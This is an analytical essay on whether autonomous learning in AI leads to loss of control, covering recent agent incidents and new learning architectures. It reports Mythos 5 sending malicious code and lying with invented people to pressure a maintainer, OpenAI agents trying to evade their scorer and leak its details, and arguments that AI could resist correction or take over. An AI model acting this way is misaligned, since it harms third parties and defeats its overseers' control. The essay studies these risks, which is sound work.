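An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows a rough comparison between models because several faced the same lax conditions. AISI had asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off to see how much the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no real-world harm.

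| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If poor security were the whole explanation, the actions should have been spread more evenly across models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, and the five other models never did. This comparison has serious flaws, because most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and a model that is better at hacking finds more ways to misbehave. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. But AISI does not think this fully explains what happened, since Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

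Mythos 5's belief that the people were part of the exercise looks more like an excuse for its attacks than their cause, at least some of the time. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

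There is also a strong case for blaming the institutions. Although OpenAI's agents broke out and AISI deliberately gave its agents a way out, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes all of that summer's incidents to a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Better monitoring might well have kept both incidents from affecting real people, but it would not have changed what the models tried to do. AISI (2026) went on to investigate failures of alignment as well as security.

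Such conduct also seems to be rare. Anthropic had found four earlier cases in which its models got into real companies' systems during misconfigured tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no others as serious. But in most of those transcripts, the model had little chance to do outside damage. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, so the larger number makes the models look safer than they are.

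### Whether the agents learned as a group

Riemer and Peter's remark that the model learned nothing is true of the weights. It is less obviously true of 1,200 agents with a shared message board. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $m_t$ for what the board held at time $t$. An agent with task $x$ then draws its next action from

$$p(\cdot \mid \theta, m_t, x).$$

The weights $\theta$ were the same on 13 July as on 8 July, but the memory $m_t$ had grown by tens of thousands of messages, so the same model acted differently on the same task. If the agents and their board count as one system, this was continual learning, with the board as external memory. It was also autonomous, because no one at OpenAI chose what the agents tried or kept.

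The board even had the three ingredients that Byrnes looks for, in crude form. Agents constantly proposed ideas and rejected some of them. When their test environments began to restart unexpectedly, one theory was that memory errors were the cause, but it lost support as other agents reported counterexamples. After one agent tried to force a restart and never came back, others warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

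The agents accumulated useful results. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent, which had the same exercise but a much larger budget and went on to direct the work of hundreds of agents. One agent invented a kind of mailbox, and another inspected one and copied the pattern. Some agents ran experiments that could only help others, giving up their own chance of passing. Agents that arrived after the first wave had gone rediscovered the board and adopted its method of signing messages. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran.

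It was poor science, though. The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had got the answer improperly, but OpenAI used no such scorer. Within hours they had answers that would have earned a perfect score, and they then spent days trying to get round the imagined check. An agent shut down once it had submitted its answer, so it could not see how it had been scored. Some agents got partly round this by leaving behind scripts that sent information about the scorer to the board, and one script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

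The events just before the attack are a stronger reason not to be reassured by frozen weights. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the shared server, which erased an earlier message board. By the evening of 8 July new agents had built another, and the agent that started it did not know of any other board. Replacing the server had erased what the earlier agents had found out, but the tendency to look for other agents remained in the weights. According to OpenAI, agents had used such boards during training since May, so training may have strengthened this tendency, but the investigators did not look into this.

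All this makes the OpenAI incident weaker evidence than it first appears for the claim that control can fail without learning. The agents defied their operators without any change in their weights, but they had a shared memory to help them. The Mythos 5 incident is better evidence because the most serious behaviour came from one agent pursuing one task, although later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

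### Frozen models that build their successors

A company could freeze every model it released and wipe every message board, and still lose track of what it was building. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) considers what happens when each generation of AI designs the next. The series can improve without any model learning while in use. People currently start every training run, as Riemer and Peter observe, but a company can automate that decision too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a fully automated research system by 2028.

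Lermen's first worry is that people could not read what such a system produced. He assumes 10,000 AI researchers, each writing 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second:

$$10^4 \times 10^3 \times 86{,}400 \approx 10^{12} \text{ tokens a day.}$$

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read $6 \times 10^8$ words a week, or about $10^8$ a day. That is one part in 10,000 of the AI researchers' output. If the number of AI researchers grew in line with the world's AI computing power, which has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, the share would fall to about one part in a million after four years.

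No manager reads everything the staff write, so the ratio alone proves little. People could rely on summaries, or on AI monitors that refer doubtful cases to them. Lermen replies that these monitors would also have to be trustworthy, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. He expects automation to improve capabilities faster than trustworthiness, because an AI system can check whether a change raises a coding score far more easily than whether it makes a model honest. People also tend to stop double-checking a process that has worked the first few times.

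He thinks progress would also feed on itself. If $C$ is the ability of AI to do AI research, and the rate of improvement is proportional to that ability, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC, \qquad C(t) = C_0 e^{kt}.$$

The exponential growth follows from the assumption. If discoveries became harder as the easy ones ran out, so that the rate grew only with $\sqrt{C}$, ability would eventually grow much more slowly, with the square of time. Lermen acknowledges that bottlenecks might slow progress, but his worry about oversight would still apply if growth were slower, because even research at a steady pace could produce more than people can check.

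Lermen sees this process ending in a misaligned system that can resist correction and prevent its own replacement. Today a company that dislikes a new model can retrain it, go back to the old one, or pause. He fears that none of these options would remain. He cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

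There is less agreement about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted them, has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). If he is right, the lack of these abilities in today's models won't protect people for long, because the same models may help to build systems that have them.

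Companies are already working on both routes. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios that Google is exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after training, while OpenAI is building an automated researcher. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* classes both as recursive self-improvement. The two may merge, since finding a way for models to learn on the job is an obvious task for an automated researcher.

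### Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano gave the best-known recent warning that does not depend on AI systems learning while in use. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He has now joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

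He told an audience in Toronto that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He considers a takeover "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). On a podcast a week later, speaking in a personal capacity, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

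His reason is that companies now train models to get high scores, which is not the same as training them to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), his example was the Mythos 5 incident, in which the agent "ran into humans as an obstacle" and lied to get past them. Yudkowsky distinguishes the goal that developers intend from the goal that a system acquires. The gap between the two is already in the weights on release day, so freezing the model offers little protection here. The gap stays hidden as long as the graders can tell good work from work that only looks good, and it can appear when the model's work becomes too hard for them to judge.

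Christiano also thinks a system could become dangerous without experience of the outside world. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. Better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

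The speed of recent progress seems to have alarmed him most. In October, AI produced a surge of new mathematics that he thinks surpassed the previous decade's, and he wonders what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but the companies are investing far more in it.

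The percentages are one expert's judgement, and the evidence behind them is uneven. The evidence from mathematics shows how quickly ability can rise where a computer can check the answers, but not what goals a more able system would have. The Mythos 5 incident is relevant to that question, but an agent that cheats to finish one task is very different from one that holds on to power for its own ends. Riemer and Peter would add that an agent's goal disappears when its loop stops. That is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI's agents had already found a way to hand unfinished work to other agents before their own loops stopped.

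### Necessary, sufficient or a matter of degree

Autonomous learning would be necessary for loss of control if people could always correct, restrain or shut down a system that lacked it. Establishing this would require ruling out every other way of losing control, including through large groups of frozen agents or a series of frozen models that each design the next. It would also require ruling out passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. This can happen with any systems that people find useful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Only one, drift, depends on a system changing during use.

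There is no known counterexample to the claim that losing control requires autonomous learning, since people stopped both of the July incidents. Defenders of the claim could also count the message board, or a whole succession of models, as an autonomous learner. But then almost any capable agent that keeps notes would also count, and the claim would no longer help anyone decide which systems to worry about.

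Autonomous learning doesn't always lead to loss of control. A coding assistant that decides what to put in its notes file learns autonomously to some extent, and its users can still switch it off. The claim that open-ended learning always leads to loss of control is more interesting, but defending it would require showing that every such system develops goals its developers would reject, that it becomes able to resist its developers, and that no supervision could prevent this. Even Byrnes doesn't go that far, since he thinks the danger lies in open-ended learning combined with weak supervision.

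That leaves the possibility that autonomous learning makes loss of control more likely. Write $L$ for the presence of autonomous learning and $C$ for loss of control. The claim is that

$$P(C \mid L) > P(C \mid \text{not } L)$$

for systems that start with equal abilities and work under equal supervision. A test would take two copies of one model, give them the same work and the same monitoring, and let only one keep what it learned. Researchers would then count how often each copy broke its limits and check whether staff could still correct it. The July incidents cannot stand in for this experiment. The agents that found OpenAI's message board were usually the ones with impossible exercises, so they had more reason to cheat in the first place.

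Learning would very probably raise the risk by making a system more capable after its last safety test. It could also change what the system tries to do, which could raise or lower the risk. A frozen model can't pick up bad habits in use, but it also can't remember corrections. For example, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board two days after the company erased the first one.

If the inequality holds, an effective ban on autonomous learning that changed nothing else would reduce the total risk by

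$$P(L)\,\bigl[P(C \mid L) - P(C \mid \text{not } L)\bigr].$$

Even without autonomous learning, the risk of losing control, $P(C \mid \text{not } L)$, would remain, and it is already large if Christiano is right about today's training.

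## The case that autonomous learning needs a new architecture

If some of the people keenest to build AI that learns autonomously are right, a ban on autonomous learning would prohibit little for now. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to found his own company, explained in July 2026 why he thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award and helped to found reinforcement learning, also called them a dead end when discussing superintelligence. Both want AI that learns for as long as it is in use, and neither thinks a company can get it by letting a released model's weights change again. They would rather build a new architecture, while some other researchers hope to adapt existing models, for example through Nested Learning, which updates different parts of a network at different speeds.

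LeCun's proposal, written with Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, comes from the paper that compared AI training to an assembly line. Dupoux and colleagues want to move the work of the people on that line into the machine. Their architecture has a System A, which learns by observation, a System B, which learns by action, and a System M, which decides when each of them learns and from what. (The names have nothing to do with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, which are fast and slow ways of thinking.)

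### Learning by watching and learning by doing

At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months, without being taught, they have specialised in human faces. System A would also learn from regularities in what it observes. Its counterpart in today's AI is self-supervised learning, in which the training program hides part of each example and the network learns to predict it.

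Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a source of data and $x$ one example from it. A task generator $\mathcal{G}$ splits the example into an input and a target, $(x_{\text{in}}, x_{\text{tar}}) = \mathcal{G}(x)$. Training then looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big),$$

the weights $\theta$ that give the network $f_\theta$ the smallest average error $\mathcal{L}$ when it predicts targets from inputs. In the pretraining of a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the target is what comes next.

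This works very well with large datasets, but somebody has to supply $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{G}$, and the formula includes no way to choose which data to look at next. A system that only observes also has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences, because it never changes one thing to see what happens.

System B would learn the way babies learn to walk. They don't begin by copying adults. They roll, crawl, stand up and fall over until something works. In symbols, the system looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected total

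$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^T r_T\,\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for its action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third as much as the same reward now. System B can find solutions that nobody has shown it, but it needs a great many attempts, and it needs a clearly specified reward, which life outside games rarely provides.

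Each system could make up for some of what the other lacks. A robot may have 200 to 300 degrees of freedom, far too many for blind trial and error. System A can shrink the search by summarising what the robot sees, grouping small movements into skills, and predicting the results of actions so that System B can reject bad ones without trying them. System B can help System A learn by pointing the camera at the objects System A predicts worst, or by picking them up.

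Engineers have already combined learning by watching with learning by trying. MuZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learned an internal simulation of Go and of video games, which it used in place of the real game when planning. Language models learn by watching in pretraining and by trying in post-training. But in these cases people decided in advance how to combine the two, whereas a child switches between them many times in one afternoon.

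### A robot finds a tin opener

System M would do that switching. It monitors a few summary signals and, in response, connects or disconnects the other parts, which include an episodic memory of past experiences. It doesn't handle the video or motor commands itself. Some signals describe how learning is going, such as prediction error or novelty. Others are built-in triggers, such as a person looking straight at the robot, or readings from the body, such as a low battery. Formally, System M is another policy, $\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$, which chooses a "meta-action" $a^m$ based on a "meta-state" $s^m$.

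A kitchen robot that found a hand-cranked tin opener in a drawer could go through much the same stages as the toddler with a new toy.

The robot picks the object up and the handles swing apart, which System A did not predict. System M registers the error, switches System A into learning mode, and has System B squeeze and turn the object, rewarding it for the actions that teach System A most. After a few minutes the robot can predict how the handles and the key move, but it has not learned what they are for.

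Then the robot's owner comes in, looks at it and opens a tin of soup. System M treats her gaze as a sign that what she is doing is worth learning, so it stops System B's experiments, points the cameras at her hands and stores the episode. System A learns that the wheel cuts into the rim, then the key turns, and then the lid comes loose.

The robot can't copy her movements exactly, because she has five fingers and it has a two-pronged gripper. Dupoux and colleagues call this the "retargeting problem". The robot could aim for the same result by its own means, or learn how her movements correspond to its own. System M now lets System B try to loosen the lid, while System A's predictions rule out most of the hopeless grips. While the robot charges at night, System M disconnects the cameras and motors and replays the day's attempts from memory, so that Systems A and B keep learning. Animals' brains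 replay experiences in sleep in a similar way.

No engineer picked the video clips, wrote a reward for using a tin opener or scheduled a training run. Today's robots often learn such skills through teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot's movements, and this limits how many skills they can learn.

System M itself learns nothing from the tin opener. Dupoux and colleagues propose keeping System M fixed for the robot's whole life, as a table of rules for when to explore, plan or act. They concede that this may seem "a bit extreme", since people pick up new ways of learning at school, but they think a fixed controller could still support learning from instruction and imagination.

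### One lifetime as one data point

The three systems are hard to start from scratch because each relies on input from others. System B needs System A's representation of the world, System A needs the data that System B collects, and System M needs meaningful error signals from both. Animals avoid this problem because evolution has prepared their brains before birth. Dupoux and colleagues propose imitating evolution with a two-level optimization, in which one learning process runs inside another.

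Let $\phi$ be a set of numbers that works like a genome. It determines the starting states $A_0$ and $B_0$ and the whole of System M:

$$A_0, B_0, M = \mathrm{Init}(\phi).$$

In the inner loop, the agent lives in an environment $Env$ and learns from it under System M's direction, for $K$ updates:

$$A_{i+1}, B_{i+1} = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, Env).$$

The outer loop scores that entire life with a function $F$, on which lower is better, and adjusts the genome before the next life begins. It looks for

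$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; F(A_0, \ldots, A_K;\; B_0, \ldots, B_K).$$

People write only the score $F$ and the environments. The outer loop finds the rest, including the rules the agent uses to select its data.

This would take an enormous amount of computation. Each simulated life gives the outer loop one data point, so Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lives, each of which involves learning from millions of data points. That makes at least $10^{12}$ data points. The simulation also has to run much faster than real time. Even at 100 times normal speed, with 1,000 lives running at once, a million lives of one simulated year each would take ten years.

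The need for realistic simulations makes this harder. For the kitchen robot to learn from its owner, its ancestors would have needed simulated owners to learn from, and Dupoux and colleagues count teachers and other social agents among the hardest things to simulate at scale. They suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable. Researchers have mostly studied these two-level problems in fairly simple settings, and the known methods scale badly to large networks.

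They call their architecture a blueprint, report no experiments with it, and think fully autonomous systems of broad scope are "probably decades away". That estimate is an informal judgement from March 2026, seven months before the surge of AI mathematics that alarmed Paul Christiano. AI systems that did research as fast as Christiano fears could shorten that time considerably, but they would still need enough computing power to run the simulated lives, unless they found a method that required less.

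Dupoux and colleagues also propose a way to measure progress that would test their case. Researchers could count how many attempts a system needs to learn an unfamiliar video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language, and compare that with what a person needs. If a language model with good notes and occasional weight updates did as well as a child, there would be much less reason to build Systems A, B and M. They don't expect this result, and they regard current methods of adapting models while they are in use as "minor variations over an overall rigid system".

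### Sutton's agent that sets its own problems

Sutton reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the world. He argues that any agent is far simpler than the world around it, if only because the world contains other agents with minds as complex as its own. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. He calls this the big world hypothesis.

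It leads him to reject synthetic data, which AI companies generate to supplement the internet, as "a big mistake". In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia, his host objected that the newest self-driving cars had learned mostly in simulators. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, answered that engineers had to repair those simulators whenever the cars drove on real roads. Javed wants the agent to build its own simulator and repair it from experience. The same objection applies to the millions of simulated lives that LeCun and his co-authors want, because people would have to write the simulated environments.

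Sutton thinks language models lack a goal as well as weights that change in use. Without a goal, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, they can't tell during ordinary interaction whether an action was good. In June 2026 he argued that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*.

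The mathematics that AI produced a few months later is strong evidence against that last claim, but not against a narrower version of it. Proof checkers and game programs apply known rules, whereas an agent in a kitchen or a company has to learn a model of how its actions change things. Sutton told Sequoia that no AI system had yet learned such a model and then planned with it. MuZero had done both, and Javed promptly narrowed the statement to models that use abstractions the system has discovered for itself.

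OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's design for an agent that discovers them. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, $o = (\pi_o, \beta_o)$, where the policy $\pi_o$ chooses the actions and $\beta_o$ decides when the option ends. Knowledge is what the agent believes will happen if it follows an option to the end. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Canadian AI institute that hosts much of Sutton's work, sets out five steps by which the agent would keep creating new abstractions. With the tin opener, they might go like this:

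1. The agent constructs a new feature from what it perceives, such as "the lid is loose".
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that solves the problem.
4. It learns a model of the option, for example that opening a tin takes half a minute and keeps both grippers busy.
5. It uses the model to plan, so that "open the tin" becomes a single step in making soup.

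The learning is open-ended by design. The agent can use features from one round as material for the next, so its concepts could grow more complex for as long as it had computing power. Sutton compares this to a baby moving from toy to toy. The baby sets itself small problems, such as whether a sound will happen again, and nobody could have built all of them in beforehand.

The whole scheme depends on a network that can keep learning without damage, and Sutton admits that researchers have wanted one for 40 years. Ordinary networks suffer catastrophic forgetting, and they also lose plasticity, which means that they gradually become unable to learn anything new. He has a remedy for each. In ordinary training, a step size sets how far every weight moves in response to an error. OaK would give each weight $w_i$ a step size $\alpha_i$ of its own:

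$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}.$$

The system learns the step sizes as well as the weights. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change the few weights that needed changing and leave old knowledge alone. Sutton and his colleagues developed continual backprop to counter the loss of plasticity. It trains a network in the usual way but regularly adds units with random weights, and training then strengthens those that prove useful.

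Javed doesn't think a company could apply these methods to a finished language model, because the model never learned the step sizes. He thinks the company would have to train a new model from scratch, which would learn how to keep learning while it learned its subject. This is a weaker claim than the talk of dead ends suggests, because the result could still be a large model trained on the internet. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as learning continues afterwards. He also accepts that the coding company Cursor already practises continual learning when it updates its models from many users' sessions at once, but he objects that one user cannot teach her own copy something specific.

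### What the companies have built

In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said of reliable continual learning that "we don't have it yet", and he gave this as the main reason he couldn't show OaK working on a large scale, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He still hopes that the core of a general agent will fit into about five pages of code.

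By July he and Javed had founded Oak Lab to build it, as Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They plan to start with a small team and eventually want to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed calls this impossible with current technology, since the memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts. Sutton answers that if computing efficiency keeps doubling every 18 months, it will improve by a factor of $2^{120/18} \approx 100$ in ten years, so a design that ran on 2,000 watts today would reach the target, though no such design exists yet.

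Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than language models before they perform better, and thinks the big companies are too committed to their products to accept that. He may be right, but if the methods are expected to do worse at first, nobody can tell from poor early results whether the approach is failing or needs more time.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), has far more money, at $1.03 billion (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). It works on world models, which LeCun defines as allowing an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products (ClawBeat, *World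 model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

LeCun's academic work gives a better idea of how far the technology has come. A robot that has practised for millions of steps can still make mistakes when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than predicted. AdaJEPA, a world model that LeCun developed with Ying Wang and two other colleagues at New York University, responds to such mismatches while it is planning (NYU CDS, *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training*, 2026). It does part of System A's job after training has ended, but it is still a long way from a controller that chooses between watching, acting and replaying memories.

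*GOALPOST* (2026) examines why such adaptation improves planning, and cites work from October by Rui Min and colleagues on how a low prediction error can mislead a planner. This matters for System M because prediction error is one of its main signals. A controller that took accurate predictions to mean that nothing was left to learn could stop too early.

David Silver, known for Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, wants to go furthest, by building a system with no pretraining. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is working on what he calls a superlearner, which would learn everything from its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs. Huang and Lin explain the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written on behalf of Sequoia, which has invested in the company. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, as Stanciuc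 (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it was valued at $5 billion and had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The investment and valuation show that investors take the idea seriously. AlphaGo's methods worked in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and Silver now has to make them work in settings that have neither.

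### Built-in objectives and Byrnes's objection

LeCun has long maintained that people could steer an autonomous learner through objectives that they build into it. He set out the idea in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a forerunner of the design with Systems A, B and M. Put simply, the agent uses its world model to predict the states $\hat{s}_1, \ldots, \hat{s}_T$ that would follow from a series of actions, and chooses the series that minimises

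$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\hat{s}_t).$$

The function $C$ is the intrinsic cost, a single number that measures how uncomfortable a state is for the agent. It plays the role of pain, hunger and pleasure. For a robot, extreme heat might have a high cost and the sight of happy people a low one. A second component, the critic, learns to anticipate future costs, but $C$ itself never changes, so learning would make the agent better at reaching its objectives without changing them. LeCun insists that $C$ stay fixed because the agent could otherwise drift towards bad behaviour.

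Steven Byrnes expects powerful AI to look much like this. He studies brain-like AI based on model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world and uses it to plan, guided by innate drives. He thinks language models lack a way to accumulate lasting knowledge, and that a longer context window can't supply one. But he works full-time on which drives would make a brain-like system safe, and he doesn't think anyone knows. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the drives LeCun suggests would probably produce an AI that tried to escape human control.

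Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, three drives that LeCun lists. A robot that dislikes a low battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. A curious robot has a reason to stop people from restricting what it explores. Removing these drives wouldn't help much, because an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and even the wish to design a better solar cell gives it a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Treating the AI well wouldn't be enough either, because, as Byrnes points out, sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and treating them kindly doesn't make them kind.

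LeCun would respond by adding social drives, such as pleasure in other people's joy. He describes these in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. In Byrnes's guess, people watch video from the robot and score each frame for whether nearby humans are happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to reproduce the scores, and programmers then freeze it and install it in $C$.

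An AI with that cost function might strap people to beds and keep them on heroin. They would be joyful, close by and full of praise, so the frozen network might give the scene the highest score. Byrnes sees no good reason to expect that the AI wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim that it certainly would. The network would be scoring scenes unlike any that people had scored, and the critic would be evaluating plans unlike any the AI had tried. The AI would also be searching for whatever scored best, so it would tend to find the cases they got wrong. In a milder example, a robot whose network gives high scores to films of happy people learns to edit them, and finds that certain strange textures score higher than any real person could.

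Freezing the cost function does not prevent this. It stops the objectives from drifting, but it also preserves any mistake in them while the agent gets better at exploiting it. Beren Millidge noticed the same weakness in reward models that are much less powerful than the systems they score. LeCun could reply that Byrnes invented the design he attacks, and a better cost function may well exist. Byrnes himself thinks kind drives are possible in principle, because most people have them. But LeCun was the one who claimed that his agent would be steerable, and he hasn't said what to put in the part that is supposed to steer it. Byrnes compares the plan to breeding a new intelligent species and only later asking whether it will care about humans. He would stop all other work on such a programme until someone had solved that problem.

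### Adaptability against control

LeCun is more cautious in his paper with Dupoux and Malik. They concede that the more freely a system explores and learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it keeps to its intended objectives. The designs also differ in which parts people still have to write.

| Design | What people write | What learns in use |
|---|---|---|
| Systems A, B and M | The score for a whole lifetime, and the simulated environments | Systems A and B |
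| OaK | The reward | Every component |
| LeCun's 2022 design, and brain-like AI as Byrnes describes it | The built-in costs or drives | The world model and the critic |

Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people could audit System M, intervene in it or constrain it. System M is a good target for oversight because it stays the same throughout the agent's life and acts on a fairly small number of signals. An inspector could log each time it switched learning on, and a company could prevent it from doing so when nobody was supervising. But each such restriction would reduce the adaptability that the design is meant to provide. A kitchen robot that could learn only in its owner's presence, for example, would get less practice. And an inspector who knew when the robot had been learning would still not know what goals Systems A and B had acquired as a result.

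OaK has no fixed controller to inspect. People would choose the reward, and the agent would then set itself problems that nobody had written down. Sutton observes that a language model's knowledge stays correct because people check it in post-training and then freeze it. He most wants to build a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent instead of "drifting off into crazy land". Even if he achieved this, the agent could still consistently pursue the wrong goal.

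Sutton and Silver accept that such systems could be harder to control than ordinary software. They also see advantages, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. An agent that lives among people could notice when its actions had unintended effects, developers could use feedback from users to refine its reward, and slow real-world steps such as medical trials would hold back reckless progress. All of this requires the agent to keep accepting corrections to its reward, which Byrnes would expect a capable agent to resist. Silver's superlearner would need that feedback more than most agents, because it would start without the knowledge of human wishes that language models get from pretraining on text.

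The two-level design also weakens one of the best arguments against the sharp left turn. Quintin Pope dismissed evolution as a guide to AI because developers don't wrap a slow outer process around a powerful inner one. Dupoux and colleagues propose to do that, and they expect some of the same problems seen in animals, whose inner drives sometimes lead to addiction or self-harm. An artificial agent with internal rewards could go wrong in similar ways. Pope's other two conditions for a repeat of the human leap were that developers leave human values out of the objective and let the inner process run unsupervised. Developers could still avoid both by scoring each simulated life partly on how the agent treated people, and by monitoring what it learned after its release.

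## How far notes and long contexts can stand in for learning

LeCun, Sutton and Silver want to replace today's models with systems that learn for as long as they run. A blogger who writes as HunterJay thinks companies could get most of the same benefits by making their existing models better at keeping notes. The essay is called *Prosaic Continual Learning* because the plan needs no theoretical breakthrough. If it works, AI that keeps learning while in use could arrive long before the new architectures.

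### The case for better notes

After finishing a task, a model would write two kinds of text. Short memories, such as the fact that a company prefers German, would go into the context window of every later session. Longer documentation would stay on disk for the model to look up. For the programmer's coding assistant, the UTC rule would be a memory, and a description of the whole appointment system would be documentation.

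The memories would eventually fill the window, but HunterJay thinks this would take long enough not to matter. Suppose the window holds a million tokens, the model needs half of them for the task at hand, and each of ten daily tasks adds 1,000 tokens of memories. The space lasts

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}.$$

If a model adds 1,000 tokens of notes a day, its context window would last 500 days. By then the company may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes, shorten them and continue. HunterJay made these figures up and considers them pessimistic, since most memories could just point to a file.

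People can hold only about ten things in mind at once, so they have to move the rest into long-term memory. An AI may not need to do this if it can keep a million tokens in its context and read perhaps 100,000 words a second.

HunterJay admits that models' notes are still poor. To write a good one, a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself would not know, and how that copy would react to being told. Some models also misuse the notes they have. Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, which Claude ignored. HunterJay would train models to do better by having them write notes after a task and then giving those notes to fresh copies, which attempt further tasks. A simple version of the reward would be

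$$R = \sum_{i=0}^{n} s_i - \lambda \ell,$$

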